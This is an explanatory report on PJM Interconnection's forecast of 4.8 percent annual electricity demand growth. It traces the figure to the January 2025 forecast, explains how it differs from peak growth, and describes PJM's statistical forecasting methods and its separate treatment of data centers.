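# PJM's Forecast of 4.8 Percent Annual Electricity Demand Growth

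## What is PJM, and why does it forecast electricity demand?

PJM Interconnection operates the high-voltage electric grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, from New Jersey to northern Illinois. More than 67 million people live there, according to PJM's *Who We Are*. Every January PJM publishes a forecast of how much electricity this territory will need over the next 20 years. In January 2025 it expected annual use to grow by 4.8 percent a year for a decade, mainly because of data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud services and artificial intelligence. Demand in the region had barely grown for most of the previous two decades.

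The name comes from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, the states that formed PJM's original core. For decades PJM was a power pool, an arrangement under which neighboring utilities shared electricity. In 2002 it became the first fully functioning regional transmission organization in the United States: a non-profit body that runs the lines of many utilities as one grid and gives competing sellers and buyers fair access to it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the federal agency that regulates PJM, has overseen the development of seven such grid operators, according to FERC's *What is PJM and what does it do?*

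### What PJM runs and what it leaves to others

PJM describes itself on its page for newcomers as a neutral organization that owns no power lines or generators. The utilities that join it still own their lines but give PJM control of them. FERC compares PJM to an air traffic control station, where controllers also direct equipment that belongs to other companies.

PJM has to keep the electricity going onto its grid equal to the electricity coming off it at every moment, and it does this largely through markets. A day ahead, power plants offer electricity at a price, and PJM picks the cheapest offers that the lines can carry. On the day itself, PJM adjusts for changes from the plan, such as a hotter afternoon or a plant that fails, at prices that it recalculates every five minutes. PJM also runs a capacity market, where it pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year, separately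 from any payment for the electricity itself.

A household in Baltimore buys electricity from the local utility that runs the poles and wires in the street, not from PJM. State utility commissions regulate the rates of investor-owned utilities, and cities and cooperative boards do the same for the utilities they run. FERC regulates wholesale sales from power plants to utilities, and the high-voltage lines that carry power across state borders. PJM has to file changes to its market rules with FERC. The state commissions can argue their case in PJM's committees but cannot vote there.

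PJM does not approve data centers either. A developer needs suitable zoning from the county or city and a connection from the local utility. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Virginia legislature's audit and review commission, found that the state's utilities can apparently make a large customer wait when the transmission lines are too weak to serve it. It is less clear whether they can do so when there are too few power plants. PJM works with the utilities to assess how a large new customer will affect the lines, but it has little power over that customer. During a heat wave in July 2026, PJM asked the US Department of Energy for an emergency order that would allow it, as a last resort, to have data centers with backup generators disconnected from the grid. PJM received the order but never used it, as Micek (2026) reported for S&P Global.

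PJM cannot order anyone to build a power plant either. In its foreword to *Assessing Electricity Resource Adequacy in Pennsylvania and PJM* (2026), the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission explains that a competition law made the state's regulated utilities separate generation from the rest of their service, and that the state now relies on PJM's markets for its supply. Virginia still makes its utilities plan for the capacity they will need, but JLARC points out that nobody plans generation centrally for the whole region. PJM's main tool is to announce how much capacity it wants for a future year and pay the plants that offer it, so it needs an estimate of demand years ahead.

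### Power, energy and the terms of the forecast

The forecast includes figures for both power and energy. Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity at a given instant, measured for large users in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW. Energy is the total electricity used over a period. A customer who draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh), and 1,000 MWh make one gigawatt-hour (GWh).

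A data center that draws 100 MW, an ordinary size for a new one according to JLARC, uses about as much power as ten Virginia towns of 10,000 people each. If it runs at that level for all 8,760 hours of the year, it uses 876,000 MWh, or 876 GWh. A factory that draws 100 MW for only eight hours a day places the same demand on the grid while it runs, but uses a third of the energy.

The forecast reports energy as net energy. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (January 2026) defines this as the output of the main generating units plus imports, minus exports. It is all the electricity the grid has to supply over a year. Electric cars raise it, and rooftop solar panels lower it because a house with panels takes less from the grid. PJM put net energy for 2026 at about 856,000 GWh, and the 100 MW data center would account for about a thousandth of that.

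Annual demand of 856,000 GWh averages about 98,000 MW, but demand varies over the year. PJM forecasts the highest level for summer and for winter, called the seasonal peak. The summer peak is larger because of air conditioning. PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) forecast a peak of about 156,400 MW, about 60 percent above the average, and put generating capacity at about 180,200 MW. PJM's winter record as of early 2025 was about 145,000 MW, set on the morning of 22 January that year, according to preliminary figures that the American Public Power Association reported.

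The distinction matters more as data centers multiply, because they run day and night in all seasons. Souder (2026), who directs system operations at PJM, describes how this affects maintenance in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*. Utilities and plant owners have long shut equipment down for repairs in the mild weeks of spring and fall, when demand is low. Those periods of low demand are now less dependable, partly because most of the new demand comes from large customers whose use varies little.

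On very hot days, PJM pays some customers to use less electricity. It later adds their reduction back to metered demand to estimate what the peak would have been otherwise, which it calls the unrestricted peak. On 2 July 2026, PJM's preliminary estimate of the reduction was about 6,100 MW, and the unrestricted peak was 168,158 MW. PJM forecasts unrestricted peaks, so comparing its forecast with raw meter readings from such a day would make the forecast look misleadingly high.

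PJM makes a separate forecast for each of its 21 zones. A zone is the territory of one utility or a group of utilities. The Commonwealth Edison zone, around Chicago, joined in 2004, and the Dominion zone, which includes most of Virginia's data centers, joined in 2005. PJM buys capacity by delivery year, which runs from 1 June to 31 May so that one purchase covers a whole summer and the winter after it.

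### The forecast and its calendar

PJM's Resource Adequacy Planning Department makes the forecast. Under *Manual 19*, PJM's rulebook for load forecasting, the department releases it before each new planning year, "typically in January" (PJM, 2026). PJM posted the 2025 forecast on 24 January 2025 and the 2026 forecast on 14 January 2026. The 20-year horizon is fairly new, as PJM's slides from October 2024 still listed 15 years (PJM, 2024).

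Work on each edition starts the summer before. Mooney (2026), in *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, lays out the sequence:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| July | PJM asks utilities about large changes in demand that its model may miss, such as new data centers |
| Early September | Utilities send their figures, and PJM begins to evaluate them |
| Later in September | Utilities present their figures to PJM's Load Analysis Subcommittee |
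| October and November | PJM continues its evaluation and shows the subcommittee which requests it has provisionally accepted |
| January | PJM presents and posts the official forecast |

The utilities therefore supply much of the information about data centers, and PJM decides how much of it to use.

PJM uses the peaks in the forecast to set how much capacity it must buy, to study whether the grid will be reliable, and to plan new transmission lines. The main capacity auction is designed to take place three years before the delivery year, and smaller auctions follow as the year approaches so that PJM can adjust. The 2026 forecast highlights three summers for comparison with the previous edition: 2026 for the last of the smaller auctions, 2028 for the next main auction, and 2031 for the transmission study.

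According to *Manual 19*, PJM uses its net energy forecast for reports to FERC and to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, and for market efficiency studies, which look at whether new lines would make power cheaper. The 4.8 percent is a growth rate for net energy. It is a good summary of how much more electricity PJM expects the region to use, but the auctions use the peak forecasts.

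PJM also makes separate short-term forecasts. One covers every hour of the next seven days, and another covers the next six hours in five-minute steps. In its review of the July 2026 heat wave, PJM (2026) judged that its forecast had performed well for the record peak. That is encouraging about how PJM handles weather, but it is very little evidence about its forecast for 2035, where the hard part is estimating how many data centers companies will build.

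### Flat demand, and the data centers of northern Virginia

PJM's summer demand reached 165,563 MW on 2 August 2006, a record that stood for almost twenty years, until demand hit an estimated 168,158 MW in July 2026. In between, demand came close to the record a few times but showed no upward trend. Of PJM's six highest summer peaks as of February 2026, one was in August 2006, two were in July 2011, one was in July 2013 and two were in June 2025.

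Peaks are only a rough measure of demand, since one exceptionally hot day can set a record that lasts for years, but figures adjusted for weather show the same trend. In January 2021, analysts at S&P Global estimated that PJM's weather-adjusted average demand had been falling for five years, since before the coronavirus pandemic. PJM was not unusual. According to the US Energy Information Administration, as quoted in *EIA Forecast Growth in Fossil Fuel Electricity Generation due to Data Centers* (2026), national demand grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2005 to 2019 and by 1.7 percent a year from 2020 to 2025.

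Efficiency seems to have been the main reason. Virginia's population grew between 2006 and 2020, but JLARC found that the state's energy demand stayed essentially flat because efficiency gains offset the population growth. Rooftop solar panels also took some demand off the grid. For a long time PJM expected little change. Its news site, PJM Inside Lines, announced both the 2021 and 2022 forecasts with the words "slight growth". The January 2023 headline was the first in that series to mention data centers.

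Virginia's electricity demand stayed flat even as the world's largest cluster of data centers was forming there. JLARC traces the cluster back to the mid-20th century, when early data processing companies settled near Washington to be close to their federal government customers. In the 1990s, an internet exchange point, where networks connect to one another, attracted telecommunications and internet companies. Fiber-optic lines, cheap and reliable power, available land and state support also helped the cluster grow. Since 2010, Virginia has exempted large data centers from sales tax on computers and other equipment, which saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

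Once an area had many data centers, they attracted more. Data takes time to travel, and even a short delay matters for uses such as financial transactions, so operators benefited from building near one another and near their users. Experienced builders and technicians also gathered there. By 2024, northern Virginia had 13 percent of the world's reported data center capacity, more than twice as much as Beijing, the next largest market. Loudoun County, west of Washington, had about half of Virginia's data center industry.

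Even so, this was a small part of PJM's demand. JLARC estimates that all of Virginia's data centers together draw about 5,050 MW, as much as 2 million Virginia households need but only about 3 percent of PJM's summer peak. At that size, savings elsewhere could offset the growth. They became less able to do so after 2020, as the floor space of Virginia's data centers more than doubled and the buildings needed more power. A typical data center used to need a few megawatts and now needs more than 100, and some campuses with several buildings need over 1,000.

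Data center growth is also no longer limited to Virginia. Some AI work, such as training large language models, does not need a fast connection to users, so companies can do it wherever they find land and power. In the 2026 forecast, PJM added data center growth in 14 zones, including those around Chicago, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh.

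## What does the 4.8 percent measure, and when was it forecast?

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that PJM expected demand to grow by an average of 4.8 percent a year over the next decade, and other outlets soon repeated the figure. It almost certainly describes net energy, the total electricity the grid has to supply over a year, and almost certainly comes from the forecast PJM posted on 24 January 2025. PJM replaced that forecast on 14 January 2026 with one in which net energy grows by 5.3 percent a year.

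### Tracing the figure

The Journal's story was out by Tuesday 13 January 2026. *America's Biggest Power Grid Operator Has an AI Problem* (2026), a summary on the technology news site Slashdot, dates from that day, as does The Independent's *East coast could soon get rolling blackouts during summer* (2026), which credits the Journal. PJM released its new forecast of 5.3 percent the next day, after the Journal's story was published. The 4.8 percent would not have come from an advance copy of that forecast either, since the figure there was 5.3.

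None of the outlets that repeated the figure specified what it measured. The AI newsletter Ben's Bites called it "average annual power growth". Slashdot wrote of "demand", The Independent of "power demand", and Futurism's *AI Data Centers Pushing Electric Grid Into Meltdown* of "demand for electricity". Any of these could mean annual energy use or the highest demand on a single day. Newser's *AI Data Centers Strain Nation's Largest Power Grid* (2026) described "electricity use" climbing nearly 5 percent a year, which fits energy better, but the wording is weak evidence because Newser was rewriting existing coverage.

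The number itself is much better evidence of what was forecast and when. PJM (2025) projected that over ten years the summer peak would grow 3.1 percent a year, the winter peak 3.8 percent and net energy 4.8 percent. A year earlier, PJM (2024) had projected 1.7, 2 and 2.4 percent for the same three measures, and the 2026 forecast has 3.6, 4.0 and 5.3 percent. Of these nine region-wide growth rates, only the 2025 forecast for net energy is 4.8 percent.

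The timing fits too. In a review of the year's events that an environmental news site carried on 13 January, PJM (2026) was still using the 2025 forecast to describe what lay ahead. The only other document the Journal might have used is a mid-year update that PJM posted on 28 July 2025. But PJM labels that update "Informational Only" on *Load Forecast Development Process*, the web page where it keeps its forecast files, and a reporter who wanted PJM's official outlook would more naturally have gone to the annual report. The identification is still an inference from the number, the measure and the date, since the wording that other outlets passed on does not settle it, but it is hard to see what else the figure could be.

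When PJM released the 2025 forecast, it focused on the summer peak, which it expected to climb by about 70,000 MW, to 220,000 MW, over 15 years, the American Public Power Association reported at the time. The 4.8 percent figure appeared inside the report, below the growth rates for the summer and winter peaks.

### Working out the growth rate

PJM expected net energy to reach 1,328,045 GWh in 2035, which was 495,264 GWh more than in 2025. Subtracting the increase gives a starting point of 832,781 GWh. The compound growth rate is the constant yearly percentage that would get from the first figure to the second:

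growth rate = (final energy ÷ starting energy)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

Dividing 1,328,045 by 832,781 gives 1.595, so PJM expected the region to use about 59 percent more electricity in 2035 than in 2025. The tenth root of 1.595 is 1.0478, which means growth of about 4.8 percent a year.

The 2026 forecast has electricity demand rising from 856,075 GWh in 2026 to 1,437,629 GWh in 2036, a ratio of 1.679. The tenth root of that ratio is 1.0532, so the annual growth rate is 5.3 percent. This is half a percentage point higher than the 4.8 percent forecast, and over ten years it raises total growth from 59 percent to 68 percent.

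Growth over the ten years totals more than 48 percent (ten times 4.8) because each year's growth builds on the last. If demand grew by 4.8 percent every year, the region would add about 40,000 GWh in the first year and about 61,000 GWh in the tenth. PJM does not claim that growth will be this steady. The 4.8 percent rate depends only on demand at the start and end of the period, so it would be the same even if most of the growth came in the last few years.

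The starting point is also a forecast. PJM calculates all its compound growth rates from the first year of the forecast, and in January 2025 it could not yet know how much electricity the region would use that year. If electricity use in 2025 turned out lower than PJM expected, use would have to grow by more than 4.8 percent a year to reach the same total in 2035.

PJM also did not expect growth to stay at 4.8 percent. At that pace, electricity use would double in about 15 years, but in the 2025 forecast it is only 78 percent higher after 20 years, at 1,482,068 GWh. That is an average of 2.9 percent a year over the 20 years, and it implies growth of only about 1.1 percent a year between 2035 and 2045. PJM expected the region to add less than a third as much electricity use in the second decade as in the first. Growth slows similarly in the 2026 forecast, to about 1.5 percent a year after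 2036.

Forecast growth also varies widely by zone. In the 2025 forecast, ten-year growth in net energy ranges from 0.2 percent a year in the slowest zone to 8.4 percent in the fastest, and the median zone grows by 1.6 percent. Expected growth is well below 4.8 percent in most of PJM's territory, but a few large, fast-growing zones raise the overall rate.

U.S. electricity use has grown faster than 4.8 percent a year before, although The Independent called that pace unprecedented. *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), by the power-grid consulting firm Grid Strategies, puts national growth at 8.5 percent a year in the 1950s, when households were buying new appliances, and 7.4 percent in the 1960s, when air conditioning spread. Growth then slowed decade by decade to 0.2 percent in the 2010s, so 4.8 percent is fast by recent standards. A small grid could grow quickly in percentage terms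 while adding much less electricity than PJM now expects to add.

### Why energy grows faster than the peak

PJM expects both peaks to grow more slowly than net energy, and the order is the same in both forecasts:

| Measure | 2025 forecast: start and end of the decade | Growth per year | 2026 forecast: start and end of the decade | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer peak | 154,144 to 209,923 MW | 3.1% | 156,373 to 222,106 MW | 3.6% |
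| Winter peak | 136,127 to 198,175 MW | 3.8% | 137,670 to 204,650 MW | 4.0% |
| Net energy | 832,781 to 1,328,045 GWh | 4.8% | 856,075 to 1,437,629 GWh | 5.3% |

The 832,781 GWh for 2025 is an average of about 95 GW over the year, compared with a summer peak of about 154 GW. PJM expected both to grow by nearly the same amount: average demand by about 56.5 GW (an additional 495,264 GWh a year) and the summer peak by 55.8 GW. Because average demand starts lower, it grows by 59 percent, while the peak grows by 36 percent.

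Energy use grows faster than peak demand when most of the new demand is steady. Air conditioners add far more to demand on a July afternoon than on average over the year, so if a region adds mostly air conditioning, its peak grows faster than its energy use. A data center that draws 100 MW around the clock adds 100 MW to both the peak and the average, which raises the average by a larger percentage because it starts lower. In *Near-term relief, long-term discomfort reveal limit to PJM capacity market fixes*, an analysis for S&P Global, Peevey and Lester (2026) attribute the faster growth of PJM's energy forecast, compared with its peak forecast, to this round-the-clock demand.

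Engineers express the relationship as a load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. A customer whose demand never changed would have a load factor of 100 percent. In the 2025 forecast, PJM's load factor rises from about 62 percent in 2025 (95.1 GW divided by 154.1 GW) to about 72 percent in 2035 (151.6 GW divided by 209.9 GW). In the 2026 forecast, it rises from about 62 percent to about 74 percent over that forecast's ten-year period.

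A higher load factor makes better use of power plants and lines that would otherwise stand idle for much of the year. It also means that demand is close to its maximum for more hours. Peevey and Lester expect PJM to need dependable power plants in a growing number of critical hours, where it could once concentrate on isolated summer peaks.

Steady demand cannot explain quite all of the difference. A perfectly steady block of new demand would add exactly as much to the average as to the peak, and PJM's figures have the average rising by about 0.8 GW more. Some of the other things in the forecast affect energy and peaks differently:

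- Batteries in homes and businesses can charge at midday and discharge in the early evening. PJM subtracts their output from the summer peak, but over a year they save no energy, and in fact waste a little each time they charge and discharge.
- Electric cars add to net energy whenever they charge, but they add to the peak only if they are charging at that hour. PJM's consultant, S&P Global, supplies an hourly charging pattern for each class of vehicle, according to Mooney (2026), in *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*.
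- Rooftop solar panels lower both measures. How much they lower the peak depends on when it comes.

The timing matters because the summer peak is moving later in the day. In Mooney's slides, its most common hour shifts from 4–5 p.m. to 5–6 p.m., and then to 6–7 p.m. Solar panels produce less as the sun gets lower, so each panel reduces a later peak by less, although it still produces as much energy over the year. More solar can therefore slow growth in energy demand while having less and less effect on the peak, which works against the rise in the load factor.

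These effects partly cancel out, and the regional totals are not enough to separate them. They also matter much less than the steady demand. If PJM had added 55.8 GW to demand in every hour of the year, net energy would still have grown by about 4.7 percent a year.

Winter peak growth falls between the other two measures for much the same reason. The winter peak starts about 18 GW below the summer peak, so a similar amount of new demand is a larger percentage of it. PJM also expects it to rise by more, 62 GW against 55.8 GW for summer, which would narrow the gap to about 12 GW by 2035. Solar panels do little to reduce the winter peak because it is most likely to come at around 8 or 9 in the morning or 7 in the evening, according to Mooney's slides.

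### Mistaking it for growth in peak demand

Applying 4.8 percent annual growth to the 2025 summer peak of 154,144 MW gives about 246,000 MW in 2035. That overstates PJM's forecast for that summer, 209,923 MW, by about 36,000 MW, or roughly a fifth of the region's present generating capacity. Even for 2045, PJM forecast only 228,544 MW.

The 4.8 percent is easy to mistake for growth in peak demand because most stories that cited it were about the risk of blackouts in heat waves and cold snaps. That risk depends on whether there is enough capacity when demand is highest, so the peak growth rates are the relevant ones. They are also high. At 3.1 percent a year, the summer peak would grow by more than a third in a decade.

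Net energy is the better starting point for estimating how much fuel power plants will burn or how much electricity customers will buy. The opposite mistake, applying the summer peak's 3.1 percent growth rate to energy, would understate the 2035 total by nearly 200,000 GWh, or about 15 percent.

In the week the Journal's story appeared, other outlets reported on PJM's new forecast, which raised all three ten-year growth rates but lowered the peak forecasts for the next several years, partly because PJM had vetted data center projects more strictly. Bloomberg Law's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026) reported that PJM had cut its peak forecast for the summer of 2027 from about 164 GW to about 160 GW. E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (2026) gave the ten-year growth rate as 3.6 percent. That rate was for the summer peak, and it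 was up from 3.1 percent, as Utility Dive noted. A reader who had just seen 4.8 percent, which is a different measure, could easily conclude that PJM had lowered its ten-year growth rate by a quarter.

Those two changes are related because lowering a forecast's starting point raises its growth rate even if the end point stays the same. PJM cut its forecast of the 2026 summer peak by 2,564 MW between the two editions. From the old starting point, growth to the new 2036 peak would be about 3.4 percent a year instead of 3.6, so part of the increase in the growth rate comes from the lower starting point and the rest from a higher end point. The two editions also cover different decades, 2025 to 2035 and 2026 to 2036. Comparing their forecasts for the same year avoids both problems. For the summer of 2040, Mooney puts the new peak forecast about 18,600 MW above the old one.

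## How does PJM forecast ordinary demand?

PJM forecasts the demand of homes, offices and factories with a statistical model, and adds data centers separately. It first estimates how much electricity each sector uses in a month for heating, for cooling and for everything else. It then puts those estimates into hourly models, along with weather and the calendar, to estimate demand in every hour of the next 20 years.

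Ordinary demand hardly grows in the forecast. The *2022 PJM Model Review* (2022), which PJM commissioned from the energy technology firm Itron, describes the baseline before adjustments as "basically flat", because use per customer was falling about as fast as the number of customers was rising. The 2026 forecast is similar. PJM made no adjustment for large loads in the zones around Atlantic City, on the Delmarva Peninsula and around Erie and Altoona in Pennsylvania, and it expects their summer peaks to grow by 0.1 percent a year or less over the decade.

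### Trends by sector

PJM starts with the electricity sales that utilities report to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). For the 2026 forecast, it fitted its residential, commercial and industrial models to monthly data from 2015 through 2024.

For homes, PJM multiplies the number of customers by the average use per customer. It estimates the number of customers from a forecast of households by Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm. PJM's *2025 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2025) gives this equation for average use in a month:

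average use = b0 × heating + b1 × last month's heating + b2 × cooling + b3 × last month's cooling + b4 × other uses

The b's are coefficients, which PJM sets so that the equation matches past sales as closely as possible. Heating, cooling and other uses are estimates that PJM builds up from the appliances people own. For heating:

heating = use by heating equipment × (people per household)^x × (income per household)^y × building factor × (heating degree days ÷ heating degree days in 2016)

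Heating degree days measure how cold a month was by adding up how far temperatures fell below a set level. The building factor reflects the size of homes and how well they hold heat. Itron supplies x and y, which set how strongly electricity use responds to household size and income. The cooling estimate has the same form, with air conditioners and hot weather in place of heaters and cold weather. The estimate for other uses has no weather term.

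Itron also supplies the appliance data, which it derives from the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook*. For each of 20 categories, from heat pumps to second refrigerators, the data cover how many households own the appliance, how efficient it is and how much electricity it uses per household. In an invented example, if 60 percent of households have central air conditioning and each system uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the average over all households is 1,200 kilowatt-hours. If each system used 10 percent less and no more households bought one, the average would fall to 1,080.

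The EIA data describe groups of states rather than PJM's zones. PJM adjusts the data using building simulations from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the utilities' own surveys, a few of which stop in 2013 or 2014. A catch-all category for devices such as game consoles and dehumidifiers has grown from about a fifth of home electricity use outside heating and cooling in 1998 to about half today, so the detailed appliance data now cover less of household demand than they used to.

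The commercial model is similar, but it starts from electricity use per square foot and scales it with an economic index. The index weights service employment at 30 percent, service output at 30 percent and the working-age population at 40 percent.

Industrial demand is harder to forecast. PJM uses industrial output and the electricity needed per dollar of output, but Moody's forecasts only employment for metropolitan areas. PJM therefore estimates local output by multiplying local employment by the state's output per worker. It then tries several models in each zone and keeps one that fits well and makes sense, but sometimes none does. Itron could not find a reasonable industrial model for the Delmarva zone, where a few large customers can sharply change total sales for reasons unrelated to the weather. In such cases, Itron would hold industrial demand at its current level and adjust it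 for plants that are known to be opening or closing.

PJM adds the sectors together to get three indexes for each zone, covering heating, cooling and other uses. It calculates the heating and cooling indexes using 2016 weather for every year, so a cold winter does not look like a trend toward electric heating. PJM can then add weather at the next stage without counting it twice.

### The hourly models

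PJM fits a separate equation for each of the 24 hours of the day in each of its 21 zones, or 504 in all. For the 2026 forecast, it used hourly data from January 2016 through August 2025. PJM adds paid reductions back to metered demand, as it does for the unrestricted peak, and adds the estimated output of rooftop solar panels.

In simplified form, each equation is:

demand = (calendar variables × other-use index) + (cold-weather variables × heating index) + (hot-weather variables × cooling index)

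Each variable has its own coefficient. The calendar variables cover the month, the day of the week and holidays. Some holidays count only in part. Independence Day, for example, has a value of 1 on a Monday but 0.4 on a Saturday, presumably because demand is lower on Saturdays anyway. Other variables mark phases of the coronavirus pandemic through April 2021, so that PJM does not treat those unusual months as normal.

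For hot weather, PJM combines temperature and humidity into a single index. Above 58 degrees Fahrenheit the formula is:

index = temperature + 0.55 × (relative humidity − 0.4) × (temperature − 58)

At 90 degrees and 60 percent humidity, the index is 93.5. PJM then measures how far the index is above each of three thresholds. For the hour from 5 to 6 p.m., the thresholds are 70, 80 and 85, so the results are 23.5, 13.5 and 8.5. On a mild afternoon, only the first would be above zero. Using three thresholds lets PJM estimate a different change in demand per degree on very hot days than on warm ones. PJM treats cold weather the same way, with thresholds of 60, 50 and 45 degrees for that hour.

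Other variables cover the weather 6 and 24 hours earlier, averages over the previous 10 and 28 days, wind, and cloud cover. Clouds reduce the need for air conditioning on hot days and increase the need for heating on cold ones. In Itron's tests on the Delmarva zone, adding cloud cover lowered the average error from 2.64 to 2.34 percent.

The sector trends enter the equation through the three indexes. If more efficient air conditioners lower a zone's cooling index by 10 percent, the demand that the equation attributes to hot weather also falls by 10 percent at any temperature. Population and economic growth raise the indexes.

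Itron also tested the method by fitting the equations to about four-fifths of the data and predicting the rest. Over five tests, the average error was only about 0.11 percentage points larger for the predicted data than for the data used in the fitting. This is good evidence that the equations can estimate demand from weather, at least in the one zone Itron tested, but much weaker evidence of how well they will predict demand in 2035, because the predicted days came from the same few years as the rest.

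### Simulating the weather

PJM can't know the weather years ahead, so it runs the hourly equations for each future year with the weather of many past years. It also shifts each past year's weather by up to six days in either direction, which gives 13 versions of each year, including the original. The 2026 forecast uses the weather from 1994 through 2024, so each future year has 403 scenarios (31 years times 13 versions).

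PJM shifts the weather to different days because demand depends on the day of the week. A heat wave that peaked on a Sunday in 1999 would have caused higher demand if it had peaked on a Monday, and the day was only chance. The 13 versions of each year share nearly the same weather, though, so the 403 scenarios cover only 31 different summers and are not independent samples.

PJM finds the highest demand of the season in each scenario, ranks the 403 peaks and takes the median, the one in the middle, as its forecast. Here is an invented example with three past summers and three versions of each, for a small zone:

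| Past summer | Weather one day earlier | Weather as it happened | Weather one day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, hottest on a Tuesday | 9,400 MW | 9,500 MW | 9,500 MW |
| Hot, hottest on a Sunday | 9,700 MW | 9,600 MW | 10,300 MW |
| Very hot, hottest on a Thursday | 10,900 MW | 10,900 MW | 10,800 MW |

The fifth-largest of the nine peaks, the median, is 9,700 MW, and that would be the forecast. The average is higher, about 10,070 MW, because the very hot summer raises it. Even if the model were perfect and the weather were like that of the past, the actual peak would be above the forecast in about half of all years. For studies of emergency conditions, PJM uses the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of the simulated peaks exceed.

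To find the regional peak, PJM adds up the zones' demand hour by hour within each scenario and takes the highest total. It uses the weather each zone had on the same past day, so Chicago can be cool while Philadelphia is hot. Adding up each zone's own peak would overstate the regional peak, because zones can peak at different times. For net energy, the measure behind the 4.8 percent, PJM adds up demand over all the hours of the year, so a single hot afternoon makes very little difference.

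PJM assumes that future weather will resemble past weather, with no warming trend. Itron found that average temperatures in the Delmarva zone had risen by about 0.8 degrees Fahrenheit per decade since 1993. The 31 years of weather that PJM uses are centered on 2009, so if that trend continued, 2036 would be about 2 degrees warmer than PJM assumes. Leaving out warming probably makes the forecast of ordinary demand a little too low in summer and too high in winter, errors that partly cancel out in net energy.

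Extreme cold in old weather data can also cause problems for the forecast. The winter of 1994 included cold far more severe than any in the data PJM uses to fit the hourly equations. When PJM was preparing the 2025 forecast, the equations gave higher winter demand for 1994 weather, relative to the summer peak, than they had a year earlier. This noticeably affected PJM's calculations of how much capacity it needed. PJM scaled those winter hours back down to match the previous forecast and left out two new cold-weather variables it had been considering. This was a judgment call, because there was little recent data on such cold.

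### Forecasts that PJM buys

Much of the forecast of ordinary demand depends on forecasts by other organizations. The two editions used these inputs:

| Input | 2025 forecast | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Past weather | 1993–2023 | 1994–2024 |
| Economic forecast from Moody's | September 2024 | September 2025 |
| EIA outlook behind the appliance data | 2023 | 2025 |

The 2025 forecast used older appliance data because the EIA skipped its 2024 outlook while it rebuilt its models. The economic data also changed, because the federal government periodically redraws the boundaries of metropolitan areas and Moody's now uses the new ones, according to *2026 Load Forecast Model Assumptions* (Mooney, 2025). Some of the change in a zone's economic figures may therefore reflect the new boundaries rather than changes in its economy.

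More households, jobs and economic output raise the forecast, as do electric cars. S&P Global estimates that car charging, which is now heavier late in the day, will be spread more evenly over the day by 2040.

PJM subtracts the output of rooftop solar from its forecast hour by hour, based on the sunshine in each weather scenario. S&P Global forecasts how many panels and batteries people will install, and UL, a testing and certification company, estimates how much the panels will produce. S&P Global assumes that people install batteries along with solar panels, and PJM assumes that these batteries will be available to discharge at the summer peak. PJM's assumption may be optimistic, since owners can have other uses for their batteries.

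According to PJM figures reported by Utility Dive, new economic forecasts lowered the predicted peak for summer 2026 by 0.5 percent from the previous edition, new electric vehicle forecasts lowered it by 0.1 percent, and changes to large loads lowered it by 0.7 percent. That is about 800 MW for the economy, 160 MW for electric vehicles and 1,100 MW for large loads. Mooney groups the economy with appliance data, so the 800 MW probably includes both. These changes account for 1.3 percentage points of the total cut of 1.6 percent. The remaining 0.3 points or so come from everything else, including new solar forecasts and the yearly refitting of the equations. These figures measure only the revisions between editions, so an input that hardly changed may still have a large effect on the forecast.

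State policies can also affect the forecast. The 2025 forecast assumed that New Jersey would reach its goal of electrifying 400,000 more homes and 20,000 more commercial spaces by the end of 2030, which mostly raised the state's projected winter peaks. The 2026 forecast included no electrification policies beyond those in the EIA's outlook.

### What changed after the 2022 review

Until the 2022 forecast, PJM modeled each day's total energy and each day's peak, and adjusted the results for solar panels and electric cars at the end. Itron's main objection was that this implicitly fixed the time of the peak. Solar panels push the peak later, and a daily model has no way to represent that. Itron made five recommendations:

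| Itron's recommendation | PJM's 2025 and 2026 forecasts |
|---|---|
| Fit the sector models to monthly data | Adopted |
| Keep the weather simulation; 20 years and 7 versions of each would be enough | Kept, with 31 years and 13 versions |
| Replace the daily models with hourly ones | Adopted, starting with the 2023 forecast |
| Apply solar, electric cars and other technologies within the simulation | Adopted |
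| Account for rising temperatures | Not adopted |

The change to monthly data addressed a complaint from companies in PJM's markets that old data had too much influence. PJM had tried using only the last ten years, but ten annual figures were too few to produce reasonable models. Monthly data provide 120 figures over the same period.

PJM was more cautious about the weather. In *Load Forecast Model Development*, Gledhill (2022) told PJM's members that PJM would test the effect of using a 20-year weather history before deciding whether to adopt it, and that it tentatively planned to include climate trends in the 2024 forecast after discussing them with members. PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026) still makes no explicit assumption about climate change. A shorter history would have partly accounted for warming, because more recent weather has been warmer on average.

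### Keeping data centers out of the model

This kind of model extends past relationships into the future, but new data centers do not follow them. The commercial model links demand to employment, output and population. A 100 MW data center draws as much power as ten small towns without adding a comparable population. The commercial appliance data do not help much either, because they have categories for lighting, refrigeration and office computers but none for data centers. Even with a perfect economic forecast, PJM could not use these equations to predict the demand from many new data centers.

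Leaving existing data centers in the historical data would also tend to make the model overstate the effect of anything else that rose as they grew, such as employment, and that error would carry into every later year of the forecast. According to Itron, data center demand in the Dominion zone rose from 1,250 MW at the start of 2020 to more than 2,500 MW in June 2022.

PJM therefore removes existing data centers from the historical data in the four zones where they matter most: Dominion, Commonwealth Edison, American Electric Power (AEP, which includes Columbus, Ohio), and Public Service Electric & Gas in New Jersey. The utilities supply hourly records of data center demand. PJM subtracts this demand from both the commercial sales data and the hourly demand data, fits the model to what remains, and then adds all the data center demand it expects, existing and new. Itron judged this approach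 correct for Dominion because data center demand there was large and growing fast.

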